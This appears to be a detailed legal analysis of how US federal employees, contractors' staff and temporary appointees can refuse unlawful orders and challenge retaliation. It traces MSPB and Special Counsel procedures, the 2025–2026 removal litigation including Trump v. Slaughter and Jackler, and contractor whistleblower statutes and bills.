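If the department said it had fired the grants official for filing reports late, the judge would examine how late they were and how much the delay mattered. The appointee's anger about the payment would count against the department, as would evidence that colleagues with equally late reports had kept their jobs.

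### How Sanicola lost

Kathyo Sanicola proved her part of the case but lost. She started as a supply technician at the Department of Veterans Affairs in Michigan in July 2023, with a two-year probationary period. Her job involved driving a government vehicle that reported its speed to her supervisors. According to the Federal Circuit's *Sanicola v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2026), she signed a statement that she would obey traffic laws, but the vehicle reported four speeding incidents over the next two months. The department dismissed her in October 2023.

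She claimed that she was really dismissed for a series of complaints about her workplace. OSC closed its investigation without finding retaliation, and she appealed to the Board. The administrative judge considered eight alleged disclosures and found that two were protected, one about colleagues' swearing and another about a refrigerator whose location broke storage regulations. Supervisors involved in the dismissal knew of both disclosures, so the judge inferred that the disclosures had contributed to it. The judge then found clear and convincing evidence that the department would have dismissed her for speeding anyway.

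On appeal, Sanicola argued that the department should have relied on her state driving record, which showed no speeding, instead of the vehicle's data. The Federal Circuit saw no reason to limit agencies to punishing speeding that the police had caught. It also declined to weigh the evidence again. The court decides legal questions for itself, but it accepts the Board's findings of fact if a reasonable person could have reached them on the evidence.

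The administrative judge's view of the facts therefore matters a great deal. Steven Oliva, a manager at the same department, appealed against his removal and raised retaliation as a defence. He had criticised how his office chose people for promotion, and several employees later accused him of harassment. FedManager's *Federal Circuit* reports that the judge found that the department had strong evidence for removing him. In May 2026 the court held that the Board could adopt the judge's Carr analysis without repeating it.

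Both employees relied on disclosures rather than refusals. But an employee who refused a plainly unlawful order could lose in the same way if they had a poor disciplinary record.

### Stays and remedies

A stay temporarily suspends a personnel action, so it is the best chance a refuser has of keeping a salary while the case continues. OSC can ask any Board member for a 45-day stay. The member has three working days to respond and must grant the stay unless it would be inappropriate. The Board can then extend it. Employees who bring their own case can also request a stay, and the Board must grant it within ten working days if it finds a stay appropriate. Few employees seem to request one. The Board's regional and field offices decided only 18 stay requests in whistleblower cases in 2024.

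If the official wins, the Board can order the agency to put them as nearly as possible in the position they would have held without the retaliation. This can include reinstatement, back pay, benefits, medical costs, other foreseeable losses and compensatory damages. The agency must also pay reasonable legal fees. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled that a Veterans Affairs field examiner could still recover her fees after the department had reinstated her with back pay (Spezzamonte, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Says Reinstated VA Worker Can Get Attorney Fees*). According to Balser's (2024) overview for Congress, *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*, the Board can also discipline the managers who retaliated.

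### How often employees succeed

Most individual right of action appeals end before a judge rules on the merits. Of the 322 that the Board's regional and field offices decided in fiscal year 2024, judges dismissed 197 and adjudicated 47, and the parties settled the other 78. Even if employees won all 47, they received a judgment in their favor in fewer than 15 per cent of these appeals. However, judges sometimes dismiss a case to give the parties more time and let the employee refile it. Some of the settlements may also have given employees much of what they wanted.

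Employees who appealed directly against adverse actions did somewhat better in 2024. Judges dismissed 49 per cent of the 1,391 appeals they decided, and 35 per cent settled. Many of those employees may not have alleged retaliation.

The annual report also shows how judges ruled on appeals of all types. Excluding appeals against the Office of Personnel Management, which mostly concern pensions, they adjudicated 328. Judges upheld the agency in 267 (81 per cent), reversed it in 50 and reduced or modified the penalty in 11. These figures give only a rough idea of a refuser's chances, since they mix retaliation claims with ordinary disciplinary cases.

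The Board's members granted 27 per cent of petitions for review in individual right of action cases, compared with 17 per cent across all cases. Retaliation rulings therefore seem more open to challenge than most. But both agencies and employees can petition, and a granted petition may only send the case back to the judge.

### What the refuser lives on

The table below shows how long the grants official might wait after complaining to OSC on the day of the dismissal. The times for the later rulings are based on the assumption that the case moves at the same pace as Sanicola's.

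| Months after dismissal | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The salary stops and the official complains to OSC |
| ½ | OSC's deadline to acknowledge the complaint |
| 1 | Usual deadline for a direct appeal instead |
| 4 | The official may go to the Board without waiting for OSC |
| 8 | OSC's deadline to decide |
| 10 | Approximate deadline to appeal, if OSC closes the case in month 8 |
| 24 | The administrative judge's initial decision |
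| 25 | That decision becomes final if neither side petitions the Board |
| 32 | The Federal Circuit rules |

A petition to the full Board can take much longer. The Board had too few members to decide petitions between 2017 and 2022, and the resulting backlog reached 3,793 cases. Oliva received his initial decision in August 2017 and the court's ruling almost nine years later. By September 2024 the Board had reduced the backlog to 226 cases. However, MSPB said in its *FY 2025 Congressional Budget Justification* that it needed 236 full-time posts and could fund only 190. It warned that delays could lead to growing back-pay bills and "unchecked whistleblower retaliation".

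Missing a deadline can add years to a case. *Fed. Circ. Scrutinizes Email Mishap In Decade-Old Wage Fight* (Lotshaw, 2026) describes a Defense Department employee who appealed his furlough to the Federal Circuit late. The Supreme Court allowed him to continue, but 13 years into the dispute the Federal Circuit was still considering whether the delay was his fault.

Sections 1214 and 1221 provide no income while the claim is pending unless the Board stays the dismissal. The official will probably have to live on savings, a partner's earnings or another job. Back pay may eventually replace the lost salary, but it doesn't cover rent in the meantime, so an official without savings has a strong reason to settle early or not to refuse the order at all.

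A stay suspends the dismissal but leaves the order in effect, so a colleague may still make the payment. If OSC finds reasonable cause during its investigation to believe that the payment broke the law, it must report this to the agency head, who has 30 days to certify what the agency has done or will do about it. But section 1214 does not let OSC block the payment, and the grantee could receive the money about two years before a judge decides whether the official should have kept their job.

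## What happened to the enforcing bodies in 2025 and 2026

The right to refuse depends on two bodies whose heads the President appoints. To keep them independent, Congress allowed him to remove the Special Counsel or a Board member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". No more than two of the Board's three members may belong to the same party, a further safeguard that Bednar (2026) describes in *The Merit Systems Protection Board's Independence Is Dead*.

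These rules matter because the government is a party to every retaliation claim. If the President can dismiss the Special Counsel and the Board's members at will, he has power over both the department that fired the grants official and the people who investigate and judge the firing. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel and the Board's chair within three days of each other, without giving a cause for either.

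### Dellinger and the Office of Special Counsel

President Biden had appointed Hampton Dellinger as Special Counsel for a term running until 2029. According to TRT World's *Trump turns to Supreme Court in bid to fire whistleblower agency head*, an email of 7 February 2025 dismissed him "effective immediately". Judge Amy Berman Jackson temporarily restored him on 12 February because the dismissal plainly conflicted with the statute. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to lift her order, arguing that courts may not dictate how long the President must employ an agency head.

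Jackson later ruled for Dellinger in full, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, stayed that ruling. Dellinger then dropped the case because, Bednar reports, he thought he had little chance in the Supreme Court. He was probably right, because in *Seila Law* (2020) the Court had refused to let Congress protect the single director of a consumer finance agency from removal. OSC also has a single head, who investigates agencies and brings cases against them.

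An OSC that is reluctant to challenge the administration does the most harm early in a case. The grants official could still go to the Board alone, but would lose an investigator's help and the chance that OSC would request a stay.

### Harris and the lost quorum

The President dismissed Cathy Harris, the Board's chair, on 10 February. She then repeatedly regained and lost her seat, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Harris v. Bessent*. A district judge restored her temporarily on 18 February and ruled fully in her favour on 4 March. A panel of the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on 28 March. The full court reversed the panel on 7 April by seven votes to four, and two days later Chief Justice Roberts suspended the ruling again.

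On 22 May, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court kept Harris out of office while the litigation continued. Its order also covered Gwynne Wilcox, whom the President had dismissed from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between private employers and workers. The Court said the government would probably show that both boards exercise "considerable executive power", CBS News reported. It did not decide whether either board fell within an exception. The interim order let the President decide who sat on the Merit Systems Protection Board for more than a year before the Court ruled on the principle.

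The Board needs two members to act, and another seat was already vacant, so it had no quorum from March until October 2025, when the Senate confirmed a new member. Bednar writes that the relatively quick return of a quorum prevented a backlog like the one that built up when the Board lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022.

Administrative judges kept deciding cases while the board lacked a quorum, but a petition for review from either side stopped a case until the quorum returned. An employee who lost before the judge could avoid the wait by going to the Federal Circuit instead of petitioning, but one who won could not avoid it if the agency petitioned. In *Rodriguez v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, the Federal Circuit treated the missing quorum as a temporary procedural defect, so employees who had won had to wait.

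Toni Savage, who had exposed contract fraud in the Army Corps of Engineers, was one of those who had to wait. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the Board ruled in her favour after her remedies had stalled for a decade. She still needed a final order when the Board lost its quorum, and her case went on hold.

### The argument for presidential control

The government has a substantial constitutional argument for these dismissals. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court accepted it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, at least for regulatory agencies. The President had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The statute protected FTC commissioners in the same words that protect the Board's members.

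The argument starts from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one President and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. He cannot do this alone, so he must act through subordinates. He can answer for their conduct only if he can dismiss those he no longer trusts. The power to remove them is therefore part of the executive power, and Congress cannot take it away.

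The majority found support for this reasoning in the First Congress, which debated removal in 1789 when it created the first departments. James Madison argued in that debate that Congress had no right to diminish the President's removal power. He described a chain in which every officer, from the lowest to the highest, depends on the President, and the President depends on the community. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a dismissed postmaster, the Court had treated the 1789 debate as settling the matter.

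Madison's chain also makes this an argument about democracy, because voters cannot hold anyone responsible at an election if an agency uses its power badly and the President cannot dismiss its leaders. The majority added that independent agencies often become more dependent on Congress instead.

The main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the FTC's protection on the ground that the agency's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The majority noted that the FTC now issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for very large penalties, and it overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

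Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress had relied on that decision for 90 years, giving dozens of agencies their powers on the understanding that the President could not dismiss their leaders over politics. She listed the Merit Systems Protection Board among the bodies likely to come under his control. She also stressed that the Constitution has no provision on removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

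The accountability argument seems weaker for a tribunal that hears complaints against the government. Few voters will follow the grants official's case, and the President will usually want the department to win it.

In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Zelinsky, Bateman and colleagues, who represented Harris, write that from 1883 the President could dismiss members of the old Civil Service Commission at will. Investigations in the Watergate era found that commissioners had themselves improperly tried to place people in government jobs. Congress responded in 1978 by creating the Board and protecting its members from such dismissal. The lawyers were arguing for their client, but they drew this account from congressional reports of the 1970s. It is good evidence of why Congress wanted the protection, though in the majority's view a good reason cannot give Congress a power it lacks.

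### Whether the Board is a court

*Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can protect the Board's members. The majority did not decide that question for judges on "non-Article III courts", such as the Tax Court, which Congress set up outside the ordinary federal judiciary. So the answer for the Board may depend on whether it is such a court or an executive agency that decides cases.

The D.C. Circuit had already treated the Merit Systems Protection Board as an executive agency when it ruled against Harris on 5 December 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists four reasons: the Board makes regulations for its own work, issues final decisions, has wide jurisdiction and can order many kinds of remedies. The court did not decide whether Congress could protect officers who only adjudicate, because it thought the Board did more than adjudicate.

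Zelinsky and colleagues replied that the Board makes no policy and that issuing final decisions is what courts do. They pointed out that it cannot hear appeals from political appointees or rule on national security questions, so its work falls outside the President's core concerns. They argued that if one of its powers went too far, the court should have struck down that power and left the members' protection in place.

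They seem right that the D.C. Circuit's reasons would apply to many tribunals. A court also makes its own procedural rules, and ordering an employer to reinstate someone is an ordinary judicial remedy. But *Slaughter* makes their position harder to defend, because the majority treated the FTC's in-house adjudication as an executive power.

There is still room to argue that the Board can be independent. The Congressional Research Service points to the majority's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it executes a mandate from Congress "against private parties". The Board, however, mostly rules on claims against the government. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) also treats independence for adjudicators as an open question. At oral argument, Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh had both worried about how the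 government's theory would affect adjudicators.

The Supreme Court refused Harris's petition on 30 June, the day after *Slaughter*, as Jarvis (2026) reported in *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. It also refused her lawyers' fallback request to have the D.C. Circuit reconsider her case in the light of *Slaughter*. In October it refused Wilcox's petition too. A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the ruling below, so the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026) goes too far in concluding that *Slaughter* now clearly extends to the NLRB. Still, the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, and for now the President can dismiss the Board's members at will.

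Stephen Kohn, who chairs a whistleblower advocacy group, called *Slaughter* a "catastrophic blow" to whistleblowers' rights (National Whistleblower Center, *Supreme Court's Trump v. Slaughter Decision to Undermine Independence of Agencies*, 2026). Much of the damage to the Board came earlier, from the May 2025 interim order that kept Harris out and the D.C. Circuit's later ruling against her. *Slaughter* mainly made a reversal much less likely.

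### Pressure on the Board

The power to dismiss Board members can influence them even if the President never uses it again. In September 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law from within the Justice Department, issued an opinion on the Board's authority to decide constitutional questions. According to Bednar, it purported to overturn one of the Board's own decisions. The Justice Department then argued that the opinion bound the Board in a case about two immigration judges the department had fired, which would in effect let one party to a dispute decide the law for the tribunal.

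The White House also pressed the Board privately, according to New York Times reporting that Moynihan relays in *Politicization in the shadow of the shadow docket*. While Henry Kerner, the Board's acting head, was being considered for a permanent leadership post, officials told him they expected him to follow the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions on presidential power. James Sherk, a White House aide who has said that every federal employee should serve at the President's pleasure, led the effort. The Times relied on unnamed people who knew about the process, so these details are less certain than those in the department's public filings.

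The case of the two immigration judges, *Jackler v. Department of Justice*, reached the Board's members soon afterwards. Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch were assistant chief immigration judges with permanent posts. The department dismissed them in February 2025 without following the procedure that section 7513 of title 5 requires before a removal, so an administrative judge reversed the dismissals.

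In March 2026 the Board's members overturned his decisions and ruled that they had no jurisdiction over the appeals. They applied a two-stage test, set out in the MSPB's *Case Report for March 27, 2026*. The Board first asks whether the employee is an "inferior officer", meaning an official with significant authority who works under a more senior officer. If so, it asks whether the officer has only limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. Congress can protect such an officer. Otherwise, the Constitution overrides section 7513 and the Board cannot hear the appeal.

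The first stage, deciding whether immigration judges are inferior officers, was fairly straightforward. They take evidence, issue subpoenas and decide whether people must leave the country, and the Supreme Court had already classed judges with similar powers at other agencies as inferior officers.

The Board's finding that immigration judges make policy is less convincing. The judges cannot set binding precedents, and their superiors can review their decisions. The Board reasoned partly that a decision becomes final if nobody appeals, and partly that immigration is important to domestic and foreign policy. By that standard, an official who merely applies an important policy to individual cases could count as making it.

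It is unclear how much the pressure affected the outcome. The Board did not give the government everything it might have wanted. It held that an agency cannot end a case simply by invoking Article II, so the employee can still have the Board decide whether section 7513 applies. The members may well have found the department's argument persuasive, but Jackler and Jaroch could not be sure of that, because the President, their opponent's superior, could dismiss the Board members who ruled against them.

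### How far *Jackler* could reach

In June 2026 the Federal Circuit agreed to have all its judges hear the case from the outset, instead of the usual three-judge panel. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August that argument was due in the autumn and that legal scholars expected the case to reach the Supreme Court.

Nathaniel Zelinsky, who represents Jackler and Jaroch as well as Harris, says that the government's theory could let the President fire every civil servant at will. The Justice Department's later filings give some support to this fear. A federal judge ruled in July that Mary Comans's dismissal from the Federal Emergency Management Agency was unlawful. In defending the dismissal, the department cited *Slaughter* and argued that the President must be able to remove anyone who exercised the functions she did. *Slaughter* helps the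 department because it often refers to the President's "subordinates" in general.

Older precedents favour the employees. In 1886 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to restrict the removal of inferior officers, and even *Myers*, its strongest earlier statement of the President's removal power, accepted the civil service law. Justice Gorsuch's concurrence in *Slaughter* noted that civil service laws ordinarily give rank-and-file employees considerable protection. If the Federal Circuit follows these precedents, it could reject the Board's test without contradicting *Slaughter*, which did not rule on inferior officers.

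The grants official probably keeps the direct appeal under *Jackler*, since someone who processes payments on instruction is unlikely to be an inferior officer. The head of the grants division might lose it, which is awkward because the head is better placed to stop an unlawful payment than almost anyone below them.

*Jackler* concerned direct appeals under section 7513, while section 1221 governs an employee's own retaliation case. But the Board also wrote, according to CBS News, that "no entity, including Congress or the Board, may place restrictions" on the President's removal power. A ban on retaliation is such a restriction. If courts took the sentence literally, an officer dismissed by the President for refusing to break a statute would have no claim. That would be hard to reconcile with the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, which is where the argument for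 the removal power starts.

### Appeals that no longer go to the Board

In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued the four rules that Wagner reported. They move several types of appeal to that office, including appeals over layoffs. Before 1978 the Civil Service Commission both managed federal personnel and judged their appeals. Bednar explains that Congress split the Commission to end the conflict between these roles. The Senate committee said at the time that without an independent Board it would probably not have given the personnel office so much power.

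A regulation cannot abolish an appeal that a statute grants. The grants official should therefore still be able to appeal a dismissal for misconduct to the Board, and sections 1214 and 1221 still govern retaliation claims. But the department could abolish the official's post in a reorganisation instead of alleging misconduct. An ordinary appeal would then go to the Office of Personnel Management, and the official would need the retaliation claim to reach the Board.

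Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career posts that influence policy, has a larger effect on the employees it covers. The Office of Personnel Management has estimated that it will cover about 50,000 posts. Moynihan identifies it as the successor to Schedule F, a plan from Trump's first term. The schedule relies on an exception in the civil service laws that, as Zelinsky and colleagues note, lets the President take posts of a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character" outside the Board's jurisdiction.

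An employee in one of these posts loses the direct appeal. Section 2302 also excludes policy-making posts, so the employee loses the statutory right to refuse, OSC's help and the individual right of action appeal. The President's order requires agencies to adopt their own rules against the same prohibited personnel practices. If the grants official's post moved into the schedule, the department that wanted the payment made would also decide whether it had punished the official for refusing.

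Section 2302 requires the exclusion to come before the personnel action, but not before the refusal. A department might therefore try to reclassify the post after the official refuses and dismiss them a few weeks later. The official could reasonably argue that the reclassification was itself retaliation, but that argument is untested.

There is a democratic case for the schedule, since people who shape policy arguably should answer to the elected President. Justice Gorsuch mentioned reclassification as a way for a President to gain more control over federal workers. But officials who help shape policy also see unlawful instructions early, and the schedule removes their protection both for refusing those instructions and for obstructing lawful ones.

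The routes open to a refuser now depend heavily on the type of post and on how the department ends the employment.

| Who refused | Ordinary appeal | Retaliation claim |
|---|---|---|
| Career employee dismissed for misconduct | The Board | OSC, then the Board |
| Career employee laid off | Office of Personnel Management | OSC, then the Board |
| Inferior officer with policymaking authority | None, under *Jackler* | Unsettled |
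| Employee in Schedule Policy/Career | None | The agency's own procedure |

### Liz Oyer's dismissal

Liz Oyer was the Justice Department's pardon attorney, a career official who advised on clemency. The department dismissed her in March 2025, citing the Attorney General's authority under Article II. Oyer has said her dismissal followed her refusal to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own guns, which he had lost after a domestic violence conviction.

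The right to refuse may not cover Oyer's case, even though many people would see it as a clear example of an official losing her job for doing it honestly. She would have to show that making the recommendation would have required her to violate a law, rule or regulation. If the law left the decision to the Attorney General's discretion, her refusal was a professional judgment about public safety rather than a refusal to break the law. The Federal Circuit similarly rejected Standley's claim because his dispute with his supervisor was about policy. Oyer's position would be stronger if the department had told her to state something she believed to be false.

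In a direct appeal, Oyer would have to overcome *Jackler*, because the department could argue that the head of an office with a role in clemency is an inferior officer with administrative authority. She could reply that she only gave advice and that her superiors made the decisions. This is a better answer than the immigration judges had, since their rulings could become final. However, the President can dismiss the members of the Board that would hear her appeal.

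She could also complain of retaliation to OSC, whose head the President can now apparently dismiss as well. If OSC closed the case, she would have to return to the same Board before she could appeal to judges with life tenure, and those judges would largely accept the Board's view of the facts. A refuser in her position therefore has several formal remedies, but nobody fully independent of the President would reassess the facts.

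### Going to court instead

Employees have started to argue that they should be able to go directly to a federal district court. The Fourth Circuit, an appeals court based in Virginia, gave this argument some encouragement. It reasoned that Congress had sent these disputes to the Board assuming that both the Board and the Special Counsel were functioning and independent. As Bednar recounts, the court sent a case back for a judge to decide whether this was still true. The difficulty is that courts would be setting aside a procedure that Congress has not repealed, based on how well it is working at a particular time.

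Congress could resolve the problem more cleanly. Bednar suggests either creating a separate court for civil service disputes or letting employees sue in district court whenever the Board lacks a quorum or cannot act in time. *Slaughter* left open whether the President can dismiss the judges of bodies like the Tax Court, so the Supreme Court might later let the President dismiss a separate civil service court's judges too. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum and supermajority requirements among the ways Congress could still restrain agencies that the President controls, but these would help little here because the employee needs the Board to act.

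A Senate bill, S. 1154, would give whistleblowers access to federal courts and jury trials, according to The National Law Review. It was introduced in March 2025 and has not left committee. The bill would protect people who make disclosures, so an official who refused an order and told nobody why might not be able to use it.

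## Contractors and temporary government appointees

Many of the people who write and run government software are not career civil servants. Some work for contractors such as Oracle, which is building a health records system for military veterans. A speaker in the House put the system's cost at nearly $50 billion, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Short-term appointees may also direct software projects. Elon Musk, who became the public face of DOGE in early 2025, was a special government employee, an appointee whom the government expects to serve no more than 130 days in a year.

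Contractors' staff, such as engineers at Oracle, work for private companies, which are not bound by the ban on prohibited personnel practices. Two other statutes protect them from retaliation. Special government employees work for the government, but their appointments may end before anyone rules on a claim.

### What contractors' staff can disclose

Section 4712 of title 41, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, applies to most civilian agencies. It protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors, grantees, subgrantees and personal services contractors, who work under an agency's supervision much as its own staff do. An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against them for disclosing information that they reasonably believe is evidence of:

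- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant;
- a gross waste of federal funds;
- an abuse of authority relating to a federal contract or grant;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety;
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a federal contract or grant.

The employee must also report to a recipient the statute covers: members of Congress and representatives of its committees, inspectors general (the watchdogs inside agencies), the Government Accountability Office, the federal employees who oversee the contract, law enforcement officials, or courts and grand juries. Journalists do not qualify. Someone inside the company counts only if their job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. A compliance officer clearly qualifies, but an engineer's immediate manager might not.

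On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring contractors to tell the White House "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. The National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) points out that an executive order cannot override the whistleblower statutes. But a manager may not know that, and may treat an employee's private conversation with a congressional committee as a breach of company rules.

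The defence counterpart, section 4701 of title 10, covers Department of Defense and NASA contracts and grants. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, it follows nearly the same steps. Since a 2024 amendment, the agency head must also notify the employee in writing of the decision and any later change to it. Neither statute applies to the intelligence agencies.

### From the inspector general to a jury

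The employee has three years from the reprisal to complain to the agency's inspector general. Unless the complaint is frivolous, does not allege anything the statute prohibits, or repeats one the employee has already pursued elsewhere, the inspector general must investigate and report within 180 days. The employee can agree to an extension of up to 180 more days.

The agency head then has 30 days to decide whether the employer retaliated. If so, the agency head can order the employer to stop the retaliation, reinstate the employee with back pay and other damages, and pay the employee's legal costs. If the employer disobeys, the agency must ask a federal court to enforce the order.

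If the agency head denies relief or does not issue an order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue the company in federal district court. The court considers the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury. The employee has two years to sue, and the company cannot use an employment contract to remove that right.

The burdens of proof are the same as in a federal employee's retaliation claim, with the company in the agency's place.

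The company is still liable if it retaliates against the engineer at an agency official's request, unless the request is a "non-discretionary directive" within that official's authority. If a contract lets the agency require the company to remove a named person from the project, the company could argue that it had no choice. The engineer might then have no claim against the company, and these statutes don't allow suits against the agency. The National Law Review says no court has decided whether an instruction under the November order could fall within this exception.

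### After the dismissal of the inspectors general

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at Defense, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services. The law allowed him to dismiss them only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She declined to reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the President could give the notice and dismiss them again.

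The offices stayed open after the dismissals, and their career staff can still investigate. But an inspector general who fears dismissal has a reason to go easy on a complaint that would embarrass the agency's leaders. A weak investigation leaves the engineer without evidence that would be expensive to gather privately. An adverse finding hurts the engineer's case further because the opponent can present it to the jury.

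Pressure on the inspector general still affects contractors' staff less than pressure on the Merit Systems Protection Board affects career employees. The inspector general cannot stop the engineer from suing once the 210 days have passed, and the judge who hears the case has life tenure. The agency head was never independent, since he or she may have approved the instruction that caused the dispute. The loss of an independent inspector general therefore matters most to engineers who cannot afford a lawsuit.

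### Whether the statutes protect a refusal

Both statutes forbid reprisals for "disclosing" information, but neither mentions refusal, so an engineer who refuses to write unlawful code but discloses nothing has no protection under them. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the 2025 reform bill, reproduced by CongressDocket, confirms this reading by listing refusal of an unlawful order among the bill's additions.

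An engineer can explain the refusal in writing to the company's compliance officer, and the explanation may count as a disclosure. This helps only to a limited extent, because the refusal itself is still not protected. An agency that fires a career employee for a protected refusal needs some other reason, but a contractor can admit that it fired the engineer for refusing an assignment. The contractor would still have to prove that it would have fired the engineer even without the disclosure. That may be hard if the engineer objected and refused in the same email, but fairly easy if the company dismisses everyone who turns down work.

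The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the government, offers a partial fallback. The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026) explains that the Act protects employees who refuse to take part in conduct they believe is fraudulent. The firm, which represents employees, won a client more than $819,000 under the Act. But the Act concerns false claims on federal money, and software that wrongly withholds benefits leaves the money in the Treasury. The engineer would need a different theory of fraud, perhaps that the company was billing for software it falsely described as meeting legal requirements.

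### The bill to protect refusals

Senator Gary Peters's bill, S. 874, would amend both statutes to protect people who refuse unlawful orders. He introduced it in March 2025, and the Senate passed it with changes in April 2026. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows that the Senate then passed a new version, S. 4631, on 21 May. The House passed its own bill, H.R. 5578, on 20 July.

The House bill, as printed in the Congressional Record, would protect people who refuse an order if carrying it out would break a law, rule or regulation that concerns a contract or grant. This clause closely follows the provision for career employees. Neither mentions reasonable belief, so an engineer who refused an order after honestly misreading the law might lose.

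The bill would also help an engineer whom an agency wanted removed. No official would have authority to request a reprisal, which would end the exception for non-discretionary directives. The agency head could propose discipline for an official who requested a reprisal. The bill would also override agreements that send such disputes to private arbitration.

Its definition of a "protected individual" includes contractors as well as their staff. An AI supplier that refused an agency's unlawful instruction might therefore claim protection. But the remedies are still orders against contractors and grantees, so this would probably help a subcontractor punished by the main contractor more than a company that had lost its contract with the agency.

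Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate. Representative Eric Burlison said the housing department's inspector general had found that weak protection discouraged contractors from coming forward. The two chambers disagreed about intelligence work. The House text leaves the existing exclusions in place and does not cover intelligence contractors, as FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reported. National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) incorrectly reported that both versions protected them.

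The contractor bill had not become law by 1 December 2026. The House took it up again on 30 November but postponed it after a member objected that there was no quorum, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Newsroom America shows that the House was considering a Senate bill this time. The objection may mean little, since members routinely use it to obtain a recorded vote, and Burlison raised it in July against a different bill that he supported. But the bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

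### Special government employees

Section 202 of title 18 defines a special government employee as an officer or employee appointed to perform temporary duties, "with or without compensation", for no more than 130 days in any 365. The limit applies to days of service, so someone who works two days a week can stay all year. The definition is part of the criminal law on conflicts of interest, which is less strict for people who keep outside jobs. The definition does not determine whether special government employees may refuse an unlawful order.

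Whether temporary appointees are protected when they refuse an unlawful order depends on title 5 of the US Code. Section 2105 generally treats someone as an employee if an authorised official has appointed them to the civil service, they perform a federal function, and a federal official supervises them. A short appointment can meet all three conditions. The employee must also hold a post covered by section 2302. Agencies usually fill temporary expert posts without open competition, which places those posts in the excepted service. Section 2302 covers that service except for confidential and policy-making posts.

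The right to refuse should therefore cover a software specialist on a 100-day appointment at a benefits agency, but it probably does not cover an adviser hired to shape policy. An appointee based at the White House may also be excluded, because section 2302 applies only to agencies. In *Haddon v. Walters* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the President's official residence was not an "executive agency" as title 5 defines the term.

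An unpaid appointee can have the same right to refuse as a paid one, because pay does not affect whether someone counts as an employee under section 2105. A volunteer without an appointment is in a weaker position. Section 3161 of title 5, which governs temporary organisations such as the one set up for DOGE, treats volunteers as federal employees for certain purposes, including conflicts of interest and compensation for injuries, but not for protection from retaliation.

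Even a covered appointee may benefit little from the right. Suppose a full-time specialist refuses an order after eight weeks and loses the job that day, with 18 weeks (126 days) left in the appointment. The specialist normally cannot appeal directly to the Board because they have not served long enough. If they complain to OSC immediately and OSC does not act, they must wait 120 days before going to the Board. By then, the appointment would have had six days left.

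The Board might eventually award 18 weeks' pay, but it could hardly reinstate the specialist to an appointment that had long expired. An unpaid appointee would have no salary to recover, but both appointees could seek legal fees and compensation for other losses. A stay would help the specialist much more, because the first 45 days alone would cover over a third of the remaining appointment. The specialist could also argue that the agency retaliated by not renewing the appointment, but would have to show that the refusal contributed to a decision that agencies often make without giving reasons.

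### An instruction to withhold benefits

Suppose a statute grants a monthly disability payment to everyone who meets its conditions. A political appointee wants the agency's software to suspend payments to anyone who has moved twice in a year, which the statute does not allow. The agency might assign the coding to a career employee, a contractor's engineer or a special government employee.

| | Career employee | Contractor's engineer | Special government employee |
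|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for refusing | Yes, if writing the code would require them to break the law | None under section 4712, which protects only disclosures | As for the career employee, unless the post is confidential or policy-making |
| Forum | OSC, then the Board, or usually a direct appeal to the Board if dismissed | Inspector general, agency head, then a district court with a jury | OSC, then the Board |
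| Main remedy | Reinstatement and back pay from the agency | Reinstatement and back pay from the company, if a disclosure led to the dismissal | Usually no more than pay for the rest of the appointment, plus other losses and fees |
| Wait before leaving the investigator | 120 days | 210 days, unless the agency head denies relief sooner | 120 days |

The career employee's claim is not certain to succeed, because the agency could argue that the statute requires it to pay claimants but places no duty on whoever writes its software. Standley lost partly for a similar reason, since the statute he cited bound only the Secretary of Defense. The employee could reply that the code itself would stop the payments, so writing it is much closer to withholding money than Standley's work was to any decision about satellites. This reply would be stronger if the employee also had to deploy the code. The special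 government employee would face the same dispute but would gain less by winning.

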